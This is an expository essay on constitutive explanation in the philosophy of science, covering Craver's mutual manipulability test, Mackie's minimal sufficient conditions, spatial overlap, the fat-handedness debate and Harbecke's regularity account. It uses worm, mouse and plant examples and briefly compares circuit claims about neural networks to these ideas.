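# Constitutive explanation: minimal sufficient conditions, spatial overlap, and the parts of neural networks

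## What a constitutive explanation claims

A constitutive explanation accounts for something a system does by the activities of its parts and how those activities fit together. Accounts of how a muscle fibre contracts or how a cell makes proteins are usually constitutive. Philosophers of science contrast this with causal explanation, which accounts for an event by what happened before it. Ylikoski, in *Causal and constitutive explanation compared*, credits the distinction to Wesley Salmon, who in 1984 separated constitutive explanation from causal, or "etiological", explanation. Constitutive explanation received little systematic attention until Carl Craver's book *Explaining the Brain* (2007) put it at the centre of the philosophy of neuroscience. Much of the argument since then concerns the difficulty that a system has many parts, most of them active, and only some of what they do helps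 make up what is being explained.

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, for example, is about a millimetre long, and biologists know all its neurons and their connections. It backs up when something touches its head. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, treat this as a behaviour that neuroscientists understand from start to finish. Two sensory neurons, ALML and ALMR, turn the touch into an electrical signal. Aided by neurotransmitters such as glutamate, the signal travels through other networks of neurons to the VA and DA motor neurons, which drive the muscles that move the worm backwards. The explanation can continue at a lower level, with the receptors and the sodium ions that carry charge across a neuron's membrane.

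### Causes of an event, constituents of a capacity

"Why does the worm back up?" could be any of several questions. Ylikoski separates them with the example of a fragile glass. One can ask how the glass became fragile, why it broke, or what makes it fragile. The answers to the first two questions are earlier events, such as something in the glass's manufacture and a blow from a hammer. The answer to the third is the glass's present molecules and the bonds between them.

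The same questions apply to the worm. Evolution and development explain how it came to be able to retreat from a touch. An experimenter with a hair explains why it retreated a moment ago. What makes it able to retreat at all is the arrangement of neurons and muscles just described, and an answer that cites this arrangement is a constitutive explanation. Ylikoski gives the two kinds of explanation matching formulas:

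- Causal: event *e* happened in circumstances *R* because of events *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ and their organisation in space and time.
- Constitutive: system *S* has capacity *k* in circumstances *T* because of its components *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ and their organisation *O*.

The formulas are alike, but the word "because" stands for a different relation in each. A cause comes before its effect and is separate from it, whereas constitution takes no time and relates things that are not separate. Craver and colleagues illustrate this with the firing of an ALML neuron, an electrical pulse that rises to a peak and then falls. The pulse does not cause its own rising phase, because the rising phase is part of the pulse. In the same way, they argue, the worm's retreat neither causes nor results from the neural firing that makes up part of it. They rely on the philosopher David Lewis's principle that a cause and its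 effect must not overlap.

Kistler (2025) resists this step in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*. He observes that the atoms of a molecule can all exist without forming a molecule if no bond holds them together. He concludes that the "parts" of a mechanism may not be parts in the sense Lewis's principle requires, so the principle alone does not rule out causation between part and whole. He leaves that question open and keeps the usual vocabulary, in which causes precede their effects and constitution holds at a single time.

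Constitution is also not simply identity. Two objects can be fragile because of different molecular structures, and one object can stay fragile while its structure changes, so fragility cannot be identical to any one of those structures. Likewise, another animal could presumably retreat from touch using a different nervous system.

Philosophers also disagree about what a constitutive explanation explains. Ylikoski holds that it is always a capacity, because "behaviour" can mean either a particular event or a standing ability, and the two need different explanations. Kaiser and Krickel (2016), in *The Metaphysics of Constitutive Mechanistic Phenomena*, hold that it is an object engaged in some process, such as a muscle fibre contracting. They argue that constituents have to occur within the thing they constitute, so that thing must take up both space and time. Craver and colleagues likewise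 describe a process that runs from an input (the tap on the head) to an output (the backward movement).

The dispute matters less for the worm than one might expect, since anyone who wants to explain its capacity to retreat will study worms that are retreating. But it does matter where the thing to be explained begins and ends. Kaiser and Krickel point out that the existence of a finished protein and the process of making it are different things to explain, even if the same account of the cell is relevant to both. Similarly, the firing of the worm's touch neurons is an earlier cause of the worm's ending up a little further back, but it occurs during the retreat itself and is part of it.

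### Mechanism, part and constitutive relevance

A constitutive explanation is about a *phenomenon*, which is something the system as a whole does. The phenomenon is usually written Ψ, and here it is the worm's backing up when something touches its head. Craver and colleagues define a *mechanism* as a collection of entities whose activities and interactions are organised in the right way to be responsible for the phenomenon. In the worm, the entities include neurons and muscle cells, and their *activities*, written Φ, include firing, signalling and contracting. A part's activity is a *constituent* of the phenomenon if it helps to make up the phenomenon rather than causing it from outside, and its relation to the phenomenon is called *constitutive relevance*.

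A part is distinct from its activity. The ALML neuron is present all day, but only its firing in response to a touch belongs in this explanation. A mechanism is also always a mechanism for something. Craver and colleagues say that there is no mechanism of the worm, only mechanisms for the things it does, and that one can identify the working parts of a stopped clock only by thinking of the clock as running. A muscle cell that belongs to the mechanism for retreat may not be part of the mechanism for digestion.

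"Part" also needs a definition, and a minimal one is enough to start with. An activity counts as an activity of a part if the region of space and time it occupies lies inside the region the phenomenon occupies. This report calls this condition *spatial overlap*, although it also covers time. Kaiser and Krickel argue that the temporal condition is indispensable, since the opening of an ion channel can help to make up a nerve impulse only if it happens during that impulse. They are less convinced by the spatial condition, and argue that a component need not always lie inside the object whose behaviour it helps to explain. Kistler requires both that the part lie within the system and that its activity fall between the input and the output.

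The definition is thin because it does not require the activity to contribute anything. If the worm is digesting bacteria while it backs away from a hair, the activity of its gut cells meets the definition because it occurs in the right region at the right time.

### The sorting problem

According to Craver (2007), a good constitutive explanation describes all and only the relevant components. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, judge any account of constitution by this standard. An explanation of the retreat that leaves out the VA and DA neurons is incomplete, because nothing in it connects the sensory signal to the muscles. One that brings in digestion includes something irrelevant. Meeting the standard therefore requires a way to identify both constituents and non-constituents.

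Some activities that occur during a phenomenon without being constituents of it are by-products, which Craver calls sterile effects. Contracting muscles give off heat inside the worm during every retreat, but if the worm would back up just as well with the heat drawn off, the heat is not a constituent. Other activities merely accompany the phenomenon. Suppose, as an invented example, that a touch on the head also excited a neuron connected only to the egg-laying muscles. That neuron would fire during every retreat as reliably as ALML does, and we could not tell the two apart by observation alone. Craver's own example is the rise in blood flow in the brain when a person performs a mental task. He excludes it on the grounds that preventing the rise does not prevent the performance.

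That suggests a test, which is to interfere and see what changes. In Craver's version, *mutual manipulability*, changing the part must change the whole, and changing the whole must change the part. But interference alone does not rule out background conditions. A worm deprived of oxygen will eventually stop retreating from anything, but a biologist who cited oxygen to explain the retreat would not have answered the question.

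Ylikoski identifies background conditions by comparison. Two laptops of the same model might differ in how fast they handle heavy tasks. Whatever they share, such as the keyboard and the hard drive, is background. A sticker on one of them is a difference, but it doesn't affect speed. If the faster laptop has twice the memory, the memory explains the difference in speed. For the worm, one might compare an animal that retreats with one whose touch neurons do not work. Both have oxygen, so oxygen is background and the touch neurons explain the difference. If the second worm were suffocating instead, oxygen would explain it.

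The line between constituent and background therefore depends partly on the question being asked. But once the comparison is settled, which differences matter depends on facts about the worms, not on who is asking.

### Sufficient conditions and the house fire

The other main tool for sorting is the logic of conditions. A condition is *necessary* for a result if the result never occurs without it, and *sufficient* if the result always occurs when it is present. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, used a simple case to show that what people call a cause is often neither necessary nor sufficient.

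Suppose a house catches fire, and experts conclude that a short circuit caused it. Mackie proposed that they mean the short circuit belonged to a set of conditions that was jointly sufficient for the fire, and that the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. They do not mean that the short circuit was necessary, since they know that an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. Nor do they mean that it was sufficient by itself, since the house would not have caught fire with nothing flammable nearby, or with a good sprinkler in the right place.

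Let A be the short circuit, B the presence of inflammable material and C the presence of a suitably placed sprinkler. Then "A and B and not-C" is sufficient for the fire. It is also a *minimal sufficient condition*, because it has nothing to spare: drop any one member and the others no longer guarantee a fire. There will be other minimal sufficient conditions, say "D and E and F" for the oil stove and its surroundings. If the fire has any necessary and sufficient condition at all, and Mackie notes that this is an assumption, then the complete list of alternatives is one:

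(A and B and not-C) or (D and E and F) or …

The short circuit is thus an **i**nsufficient but **n**ecessary part of an **u**nnecessary but **s**ufficient condition. Mackie calls such a part an *INUS condition*, after the initials. In his general definition, X is whatever has to accompany A, and Y is all the alternative routes to the result P taken together. A is an INUS condition of P exactly when some X and Y make "(A and X) or Y" both necessary and sufficient for P, though neither A nor X is sufficient alone. He adds that "A and X" must not be the only route to P. If it is, or if A is sufficient by itself, he calls A "at least" an INUS condition.

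Calling A a "necessary part" means only that X is not sufficient without A. Another condition, K, might replace A, so that "K and X" is also a minimal sufficient condition. A minimal set need not be the smallest sufficient set. A set of three conditions is minimal if none can be removed without making the rest insufficient, even if a different set of two would also be sufficient.

Two further points in Mackie's analysis affect what we can conclude from a single case. First, the claim that the short circuit caused *this* fire requires more than that short circuits figure somewhere in the formula. The short circuit must have happened, B and not-C must have held, and any sufficient set without the short circuit must have been absent. Second, conditions are sufficient only relative to a range of cases, which Mackie calls a causal field. "What causes influenza?" has one answer for human beings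 in general and another for people already exposed to the virus, much as the laptop question changes with the choice of the second laptop.

Mackie used the notion of a minimal sufficient condition to analyze causes, but it does not depend on which thing comes first, and philosophers have since applied it to parts and wholes. Regularity accounts of constitution count an activity as a constituent if it belongs to a minimal sufficient condition of the phenomenon and meets some further conditions. These accounts are attractive because they can include activities that are neither sufficient nor necessary on their own. In the worm, for example, the firing of one touch neuron does not produce a retreat if the motor neurons are dead, so it is not sufficient. It may not be necessary either, since Kistler reports that several neurons sensitive to harsh touch, among them ASH and CEP, respond in parallel.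 If any one of these could set off the retreat, each would still be a non-redundant member of some sufficient set.

The worm example also shows why the added clauses are needed. The touch of the hair is a non-redundant member of a sufficient set too, but the hair is not part of the worm.

### Circuits in neural networks

An artificial neural network turns input numbers into output numbers in a series of steps, its *layers*. Each layer combines the numbers that earlier layers computed, using weights set by training, and passes on the result. The numbers that a layer computes for a particular input are its *activations*. A language model, a network that predicts text, splits its input into words or pieces of words and computes a set of activations for each piece. Many of its layers contain *attention heads*, units that carry information from one position in the text to another. A head computes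 how much to draw from each earlier piece and mixes information from those pieces in that proportion.

Researchers also describe networks in terms of *features*, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to properties of the input, such as the text being in French. A feature may be spread over many neurons, and one neuron may take part in many features. An *intervention on an activation* replaces a number the network has computed with a different one, such as zero or the value from another input, and then lets the rest of the computation run. A *circuit* is a set of components (neurons, heads or features) and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, produces a given behaviour of the network.

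A claim about a circuit resembles a claim about the worm. Suppose someone reports that a language model closes brackets correctly and that six attention heads, connected in a certain way, are responsible. The phenomenon is the closing of brackets, the parts are the heads, and the organisation is the way they are connected. The training run is part of the causal explanation of how the model acquired the capacity, as development is for the worm, and the prompt corresponds to the hair.

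The sorting problem also arises for neural networks. In many networks nearly every component computes something on every input, so being active while the network closes a bracket doesn't distinguish the relevant components from the rest. Some activations may track the open bracket although no later step uses them, like the heat of the muscles. Others may be necessary but uninformative, like oxygen. Someone studying a network can read and overwrite any activation, which is a large advantage over the biologist. However, a worm is already divided into cells, while a network can be divided in several ways, and it is not obvious which of them gives the parts that an explanation should mention.

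That is enough to call a circuit claim a candidate for constitutive explanation, leaving open for now whether it succeeds as one. For both the worm and the network, researchers start with a phenomenon and a list of parts, and must decide which of the parts' activities belong in the explanation and how to test for that.

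## Picking out candidate parts by spatial overlap

To list candidate parts, a researcher chooses a system and one of its activities, decides when that activity starts and stops, and writes down everything that goes on inside the system during that time. For the retreating worm, the system is the animal and the period runs from the touch to the end of the backward movement, so the list includes both the firing of ALML and digestion. The list can be too long at this stage, provided that it omits nothing the explanation needs and that there is a reliable way to shorten it, but both conditions are hard to meet.

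### Phenomena that take up space and time

The procedure assumes that a phenomenon has a place and a duration. It has both if Kaiser and Krickel are right that a phenomenon is an "object-involving occurrent", meaning an object engaged in some process. The occurrent can also be an event or a state.

They arrive at this definition by rejecting four others from the literature, each of which would undermine the search for parts. If the phenomenon were only an input and an output, such as a muscle fibre being relaxed at one moment and contracted at a later one, the mechanism would operate between the two, and nothing in it would happen during the phenomenon. If the phenomenon were an end state, such as there being two cells where there had been one, the mechanism would be over before the phenomenon began and would simply be its cause. If it were a disposition, as Ylikoski holds, it could be present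 while nothing was happening. And if it were a behaviour considered apart from the thing that behaves, such as contraction apart from any fibre, it would have no spatial parts, because only the thing that contracts has them.

The case against dispositions is the least secure of these. It relies on an assumption adopted from Craver and his allies, that a mechanism consists of things actually happening. Kaiser and Krickel concede that a philosopher who took mechanisms to consist of dispositions could use those mechanisms to explain dispositions.

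They also insist that the object is distinct from the mechanism, although Craver often writes of "the behaviour of the mechanism as a whole". A volume of gas cools because its molecules slow down, but it would be odd to say that the slowing-down cools. Also, if the boundary were the mechanism's own, nobody could draw it without already knowing the mechanism's parts, which are what the search is meant to find. So the boundary has to belong to something larger that we can recognise beforehand, such as a cell with its membrane or a mouse with its skin. Immune systems and ecosystems have vaguer edges, so even this first step takes some judgement.

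### Statues, clay and outside causes

"Constitution" has another use in metaphysics, and Kaiser and Krickel warn against confusing the two. The standard example is a statue and the lump of clay it is made of, which are in exactly the same place. Squashing the statue flat destroys it but not the lump, so many philosophers conclude that the lump constitutes the statue without being identical to it.

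Mechanistic constitution also relates things that share a place, and most philosophers deny that either kind of constitution is causal. But the lump *coincides* with the statue, filling its whole region, whereas ALML's firing fills a tiny part of the worm for part of the retreat. Even taken together, the constituents of a phenomenon generally don't coincide with it, because its region also contains parts of other mechanisms. A dividing cell, for example, contains ribosomes, which make proteins. The statue is of little help in picking out constituents, because every bit of its clay counts towards the lump, whereas the difficulty with cells and worms is sorting the relevant parts from the irrelevant ones.

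Containment is good at separating constituents from ordinary causes. Kaiser and Krickel compare the contraction of a muscle fibre with the spread of brown fur through a population of mice. Calcium ions are released inside the fibre while it contracts, so their release is a candidate constituent. Predators that killed the more visible mice acted before brown fur became common and were never part of the population, so they are causes. The hair that touches the worm is also a cause, because it is outside the worm. Researchers can often tell constituents from causes by looking at where and when things happen, before doing any experiment.

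Events inside the region can still cause one another. ALML's firing is one of the causes of the motor neurons' firing, and both are parts of the retreat. This is possible because the two firings occupy different places and times.

### Too many parts and too few

A car's mud-flaps are inside the region the car occupies when it accelerates, and they swing as it does so, but no mechanic would mention them in explaining the acceleration. Kaiser and Krickel distinguish *parthood* in an object from *componency* in a mechanism, and spatial containment establishes only parthood. Centrioles, small structures that a cell uses when it divides, are parts of the cell while it is making proteins, but they are not components of the mechanism for making proteins.

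Cases where something seems to belong in the explanation but lies outside the boundary are more worrying. One example is the starburst amacrine cell in the retina. Each of its branches, or dendrites, releases neurotransmitter when an image moves along it from the cell body towards the tip, but not when the image moves the other way. The phenomenon here is a single dendrite's response to direction. Calcium channels and synapses inside the dendrite explain part of it. But when an image moves towards the cell body, it also moves outward along a neighbouring cell's dendrite that points the opposite way, and that dendrite then inhibits the first. The neighbouring dendrite isn't part of the first, so the procedure doesn't list its activity.

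Moving the boundary outward to include the neighbours would change what is being explained, because the enlarged system responds to motion in every direction and the thing to be explained was a preference for one. Neuroscientists also ascribe the preference to the dendrite. They have found that it persists when drugs block the receptors through which the neighbours inhibit the dendrite, so the dendrite can evidently produce the preference on its own.

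That last finding helps defenders of containment, because if the preference survives without the neighbours, they can describe the neighbours as outside influences that strengthen something the dendrite already does. The direction-selective ganglion cell, which receives signals from starburst dendrites, is harder to reconcile with containment. It also responds to motion in one direction, but it appears to have no internal machinery for this. Starburst cells suppress its response to the opposite direction, and when experimenters eliminate them, the selectivity disappears. Defenders of containment have to say that this selectivity has mainly causes and few constituents. That position is consistent, but it makes the type of explanation depend on which cell a researcher happened to name as the system.

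Kaiser and Krickel faced a smaller version of the problem with the nerve impulse, whose mechanism includes ions outside the neuron. They weakened the requirement so that every component must act during the phenomenon, but only most components must lie inside the object. They disagree about the exceptions. One requires every component to be inside at some point while the mechanism runs, and the other allows components that never are. The weaker requirement allows for the ions, but not for the ganglion cell if most of the relevant activity is outside the cell. Because it concerns only the majority of components, it also cannot determine whether a particular activity outside the object is part of the mechanism.

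### Craver's test in two directions

In *Explaining the Brain*, Craver deals with the excess candidates by keeping containment as a first condition and adding experiments in two directions. In a bottom-up experiment, a researcher interferes with or stimulates a part and observes the whole. A surgeon unintentionally performed one when removing much of Henry Molaison's hippocampus to relieve his epilepsy, after which Molaison could form hardly any new long-term memories. In a top-down experiment, a researcher activates the whole and observes the part, for example by scanning a volunteer's brain during a task.

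Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, quote the passage in which Craver says what these experiments would establish. Let S be the system and X one of its parts. Craver gives two sufficient conditions:

- **Relevance.** X's Φ-ing is relevant to S's Ψ-ing if one can change S's Ψ-ing by intervening on X's Φ-ing, and can also change X's Φ-ing by manipulating S's Ψ-ing.
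- **Irrelevance.** X's Φ-ing is irrelevant to S's Ψ-ing if one can do neither of these things.

The Morris water maze, a common laboratory task, illustrates both conditions. A mouse swims in a pool of cloudy liquid until it finds a platform hidden under the surface. Changing the activity of the hippocampus, which builds spatial maps, changes how soon the mouse gets there. Starting the mouse at a different spot changes the activity of the hippocampus. So the hippocampus's activity is relevant. Krickel's *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance* contrasts it with the activity of a normal mouse's stomach, which neither affects the swim nor responds to it.

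The conditions do not cover cases where one manipulation works and the other fails. Craver's example of a background condition, which Krickel discusses, is such a case. A volunteer sees the first letters of a word and completes it. Stopping the volunteer's heart would prevent the volunteer from completing the word, but giving the volunteer a different word does not change the heartbeat.

The rise in blood flow during a mental task, which Craver excludes from the explanation, shows the opposite pattern. It occurs in the volunteer's head during the task, so it passes the containment test. Setting the task produces the rise, so the top-down manipulation works. The bottom-up manipulation fails if, as Craver holds, keeping blood flow at its resting level would leave performance intact. In that case the rise is a by-product, though researchers can use it to find where neurons are active.

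Much here depends on how one describes the activity. Cutting off the blood supply would soon stop the performance, so unqualified "blood flow" behaves like the heartbeat. Only "the rise in blood flow above its resting level" behaves as Craver says. A researcher who ran the bottom-up experiment by clamping an artery would test the wrong variable and could mistake a by-product for a constituent.

The mud-flaps resemble the rise in blood flow. Removing them doesn't affect the car's acceleration, except by making the car slightly lighter, but pressing the accelerator makes them swing.

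| Activity and phenomenon | Does changing the part change the whole? | Does changing the whole change the part? | Result under Craver's two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampal mapping, in a mouse finding the platform | Yes | Yes | Relevant |
| Stomach activity, in the same mouse | No | No | Irrelevant |
| Heartbeat, in completing a word | Yes | No | None |
| Rise in local blood flow, in a mental task | No | Yes | None |
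| Swinging of mud-flaps, in a car accelerating | No | Yes | None |

Taken literally, then, the two conditions don't settle whether the mud-flaps are relevant, though these were the simplest example of an irrelevant part. Baumgartner and Gebharter solve this problem by reading Craver as offering a definition: an activity is a constituent if and only if it lies within the phenomenon and both manipulations are possible. A one-way result then excludes the activity, which is correct for the last three rows. They acknowledge that Mark Couch, who favours a regularity account, reads Craver as giving only a sufficient condition for relevance, but they think Craver's text counts against that reading.

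If an experimenter silences one touch neuron and others take over, the worm retreats as before and the silenced neuron appears to do nothing. Baumgartner and Gebharter note that the test assumes the experimenter has intervened further to cancel this compensation. The test also requires an activity to be inside the boundary, so it still excludes the starburst cells from the ganglion cell's mechanism, however strongly they affect it.

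### Why nobody can intervene surgically on the whole

The experimenter starts the volunteer on the task by speaking, and the words set off activity in the ears and then in one brain region after another. The experimenter has "manipulated the whole", but only by acting on some of its parts. Baumgartner and Gebharter argue from this that the top-down half of Craver's test is impossible.

Craver takes the idea of an intervention from James Woodward, whose theory explains causation by what would happen if someone manipulated things. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything off the path between them stays fixed. The theory treats X and Y as variables, quantities that can take different values. An intervention I on X *with respect to* Y has to meet four conditions:

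- I causes X.
- I overrides the other causes of X.
- Every causal path from I to Y goes through X.
- I is statistically independent of any cause of Y that lies on a path avoiding X.

The third condition makes an intervention *surgical*. Without it, a change in Y might be due to something else the experimenter disturbed.

The argument needs two further premises, both of which Craver accepts. The first is that the whole *supervenes* on its parts, meaning that what the whole does cannot change unless something the parts do changes. The second is that constitution is not a kind of causation. Baumgartner and Gebharter's example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Potassium ions leave certain cells, the water pressure in those cells drops, and their tissue collapses. Let Ψ be the folding and Φ the release of potassium.

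1. Assume that Φ is a constituent of Ψ. By Craver's test there must be an intervention I on Ψ with respect to Φ that changes both.
2. Since I changes Ψ, and Ψ supervenes on what the parts do, I also brings about a change in the activity of at least one part.
3. On Woodward's theory, that makes I a cause of the part's activity as well as of Ψ.
4. I can cause both in only three ways. It can act on the part through Ψ, or on Ψ through the part, or on each by a separate path. The first two put a causal link between the whole and its part, which the second premise forbids. The separate paths are all that remain.
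5. If the part's activity is Φ, then I reaches Φ by a path that avoids Ψ, and I was not an intervention on Ψ with respect to Φ after all. If I leaves Φ unchanged, it may still be an intervention, but it does nothing to show that Φ is a constituent.

Either way, the assumption in the first step fails. The same reasoning applies to any phenomenon, so if Craver's test defines what a constituent is, no phenomenon has constituents. Touching the leaf with a finger causes both the folding and the potassium release, so it is not a surgical intervention on the folding. Philosophers call such a manipulation *fat-handed*.

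Someone can change the potassium in a cell without moving the leaf, but moving the leaf always changes something in its cells.

### Giving up a premise, or changing the definition

Bert Leuridan accepts the reasoning but rejects the premise that constitution is not causal. On his view, a part and its whole cause each other. That makes interventions possible again, but Baumgartner and Gebharter point out that such causes are strange, because they overlap their effects, act on them instantly and form causal loops. Few philosophers in this debate have accepted his view.

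Woodward changed the definition of an intervention instead. In his later version, an intervention on Ψ may also affect Φ by a path that avoids Ψ, as long as that path runs through something on which Ψ supervenes. Touching the leaf then counts as an intervention on the folding. But Woodward's account of causation now implies that the folding and the potassium release cause each other, which contradicts the second premise again. Baumgartner and Gebharter therefore add that X causes Y only if changing X at one time can change Y at a strictly later time. A whole and its parts change at the same time, so they no longer count as cause and effect, and this removes the contradiction.

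However, the evidence for constitution disappears with it. If every manipulation of the leaf is a common cause of the folding and the potassium release, the common cause already explains why the two change together, and a model without constitution predicts the same experimental results. According to Baumgartner and Gebharter, that model doesn't explain why nobody ever finds a way to move the leaf without disturbing the cells. They propose treating repeated failure to find one as evidence for constitution, and admit that such evidence is always provisional. Baumgartner and Casini later developed the idea into the No De-Coupling theory. As Şerban and Holm summarise it in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, the theory holds that constitution best explains why nobody can break the coupling.

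Krickel objects that the 2015 proposal cannot exclude a windshield. The proposal applies to a set of parts and requires that every intervention on the whole also change at least one member of the set. Stopping a moving car by smashing it with a huge hammer also destroys the windshield. If the set contains the windshield, the engine and the wheels, any way of stopping the car will affect some member, so the set passes with the windshield in it. She also doubts that scientists reason this way, since they would have to try indefinitely many interventions before they could justify a conclusion.

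### The exchange on the Brains blog

In *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, a post on the philosophy of mind site Brains, Gualtiero Piccinini thought the objection to Craver had to be wrong, because scientists manipulate wholes through their parts and parts through their wholes all the time. In his account, scientists running a bottom-up experiment change one part, which affects other parts, and these together make up the whole and produce its output. In a top-down experiment, they change the input to the whole, and the effects reach the part of interest. Both kinds of experiment mix causal links with constitutive ones.

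In his example, pushing a shopping cart full of groceries also pushes the groceries. He thought there was only one push, which affects the groceries because they are part of the loaded cart, and that it was a mistake to count separate causal paths to the cart and the groceries. In 2007, Craver and Bechtel had similarly analysed apparent causation between levels as a hybrid of constitution and ordinary causation within a single level.

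Baumgartner replied in the comments by listing five assumptions and asking Piccinini which he rejected:

1. Constitution is a non-causal dependence.
2. A whole's behaviour supervenes on its constituents without being identical to them.
3. Woodward's theory of causation is correct.
4. An intervention on X with respect to Y has no causal path to Y that avoids X.
5. Causal paths are the same only if they contain the same variables in the same order.

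Piccinini answered that he rejected none of these as such. He denied that an intervention could cause both the whole's behaviour and the part's in only three ways, and proposed a fourth, a mixed path that is partly causal and partly constitutive. Baumgartner asked him to define such a path. He added that, on Woodward's theory, the intervention would still cause both variables in the ordinary sense, whatever other relations held. He thought the cart example did not help, because a cart and its groceries are separate things and the cart pushes the groceries.

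Baumgartner seems right about the formal point. Anyone who accepts all five assumptions must accept the conclusion, and Woodward's framework counts paths by variables rather than by pushes. Piccinini also claimed that Craver used his own notion of an intervention, designed for parts and wholes. But Baumgartner and Krickel observed that, even in Craver's version, the intervention must not affect the second variable directly.

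That shows that this definition fails to describe the experiments, not that they are impossible. Felipe Romero, who had published a version of the surgicality argument himself, made the same point in the same exchange. He was criticising one way of formalising Craver's idea, and he hoped the idea would survive in another.

### Temporal parts of the phenomenon

Krickel offers such a formalisation. She starts from the argument that a whole and its part cannot be cause and effect because they overlap and so are not distinct events. But one can divide the mouse's swim into successive stages. An early stage ends before a given burst of hippocampal activity begins, and a late stage starts after the burst has ended. The burst overlaps neither stage, so it can be an effect of the early stage and a cause of the late one.

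A *temporal part* of the swim, in her sense, is the same mouse doing something that starts later or ends earlier than the swim as a whole. A *spatial part* is something smaller than the mouse, such as its hippocampus, doing something while the mouse swims. X's Φ-ing is then constitutively relevant to S's Ψ-ing exactly when:

- X's Φ-ing is a spatial part of S's Ψ-ing,
- some temporal part of S's Ψ-ing causes X's Φ-ing, and
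- X's Φ-ing causes some temporal part of S's Ψ-ing.

Suppose the mouse enters the pool at time *t*₁, its hippocampus is active in a certain way at *t*₃, and it finds the platform at *t*₄. If it had entered at a different place, its hippocampus would have been in a different state at *t*₃. If that state had been different, the mouse might have found the platform later. Both causal conditions hold, so the hippocampus's activity is a constituent of the swim. An earlier stage of the swim causes this activity, and the activity causes a later stage, but the relation between the activity and the whole swim is not causal. Krickel still needs Woodward's looser notion of an intervention, because each stage of the swim has its own constituents that change along with it.

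Her conditions concern one swim by one mouse, and nobody can alter a swim that has already happened. She suggests comparing two swims that differ as little as possible except in the hippocampus's activity, then two that differ only in where the mouse enters, and repeating this with many animals. Many animals are needed because any one mouse may be unusual. If one mouse's stomach growls when it swims fast, and the growling disturbs its movements, then the growling is a constituent of that mouse's swim but not of mouse swimming in general.

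The account also correctly excludes the by-products. Earlier stages of a mental task increase blood flow, but the increase makes no difference to later stages, so it is not a constituent. The mud-flaps are not constituents either, for the same reason.

Background conditions such as the heartbeat are harder to rule out. Completing a word barely affects the heart, so the heartbeat fails the second condition. But when a mouse swims, the effort speeds up its heart, and the faster heartbeat helps it keep swimming, which appears to satisfy all three conditions. That may be the correct result if the phenomenon is swimming. If the phenomenon is finding one's way, however, the heart qualifies only because the mouse is exerting itself, and nothing in Krickel's conditions excludes it.

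Another difficulty is that a component active at the very start of the phenomenon has no earlier stage to cause it, and one active at the very end has no later stage to affect. Krickel responds by dividing the first and last stages more finely. This works when there is a delay, as between a change in a car's engine and a change in the car's speed. In the Brains discussion she conceded that it might not work for the turning of the wheels and the movement of the car, which change at the same moment. Yet the wheels are a very clear case of a constituent of the car's movement.

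Other replies keep more of Craver's original view. Prychitko (2019), in *The Causal Situationist Account of Constitutive Relevance*, starts from three of his claims: experiments across levels establish relevance, those experiments are interventions, and a mechanism and its components do not cause each other. She argues that no earlier account respected all three, and offers one meant to do so. Craver and colleagues reject the charge that he confused causation with constitution. They now explain relevance as causal betweenness, meaning that an activity lies causally between the phenomenon's input and its output.

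Couch raised a different objection in the Brains discussion. He thinks mutual manipulability is a way to find constituents but doesn't explain what makes something a constituent. His own account, like Jens Harbecke's, uses minimal sufficient conditions and doesn't mention interventions.

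## Defining a constituent by minimal sufficient conditions

A rat injected with a drug that blocks NMDA receptors (proteins at the junctions between nerve cells) becomes worse at learning its way around. Craver's test requires the drug to affect the learning only through the receptors. Harbecke (2014), in *Regularity Constitution and the Location of Mechanistic Levels*, doubts that there is any fact about whether it does, because the receptors' activity and the learning happen in the same region of space and time. His earlier definition, in *Mechanistic Constitution in Neurobiological Explanations* (2010), avoids the question because it concerns only which kinds of activity occur together and where, and doesn't mention interventions.

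### Harbecke's three clauses

The definition relates *types* of activity, such as receptor activation in general, rather than what one receptor did on one afternoon. Harbecke treats a type as something that a region of space and time can have. Where others speak of an active receptor, he speaks of a region that hosts one. In his 2014 wording, a type Φ constitutes a type Ψ if and only if:

1. Φ belongs to a minimal sufficient condition of Ψ. If X₁ stands for the rest of that condition, the whole of it is "Φ and X₁".
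2. "Φ and X₁" is one entry in a list of alternatives, "(Φ and X₁) or X₂ or … or Xₙ". Each entry is a minimal sufficient condition of Ψ, and the list as a whole is *minimally necessary* for Ψ.
3. Whenever Φ and X₁ occur together, (a) the regions that have them are part of a region that has Ψ, and (b) that region is in turn part of the fused regions of Φ and X₁.

A list is minimally necessary if Ψ never occurs without at least one entry on the list, and removing any entry would make this false. The 2010 text split the third clause into two conditions, which Harbecke merged after a referee found the wording ambiguous.

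The first two clauses adapt Mackie's analysis of the house fire, and the third concerns spatial overlap. Part (a) of the third clause is the familiar requirement that constituents lie within the phenomenon, which excludes the hair from the explanation of the worm's retreat. Part (b) requires the phenomenon to lie within the region its constituents occupy together. Harbecke gives two reasons for (b). First, he thinks it would be strange if the neural mechanisms of learning were all inside the rat while some of the learning happened outside it. If some learning did happen outside, there would have to be relevant lower-level activities there too. Second, (b) allows the definition to show when a phenomenon is identical to its mechanism, since two regions that are each part of the other are the same region.

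The regularity account relies on overlap more than Craver's test does, because Craver requires only that each constituent lie inside the phenomenon, whereas Harbecke also requires the constituents to fill it. In 2018, Harbecke counted it as a merit that the definition leaves only the notion of parthood in space and time undefined.

### Four activities in one region

In an invented system that illustrates each clause, four parts lie inside the region where Ψ occurs, and their activities are A, B, C and D. Ψ occurs exactly when A occurs together with B, C or both. D occurs at random and affects nothing.

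| Activities | Do they guarantee Ψ? | Are they a minimal sufficient condition? |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | No |
| B and C | No | No |
| A and B | Yes | Yes |
| A and C | Yes | Yes |
| A, B and C | Yes | No, because either B or C can go |
| A, B and D | Yes | No, because D can go |

The minimal sufficient conditions are {A, B} and {A, C}. A is in both, B and C are in one each, and D is in neither, because removing D from any sufficient set leaves the set sufficient. The list "(A and B) or (A and C)" is also minimally necessary. Ψ never occurs without at least one of the two pairs, and the list needs both pairs because Ψ sometimes occurs without C and sometimes without B.

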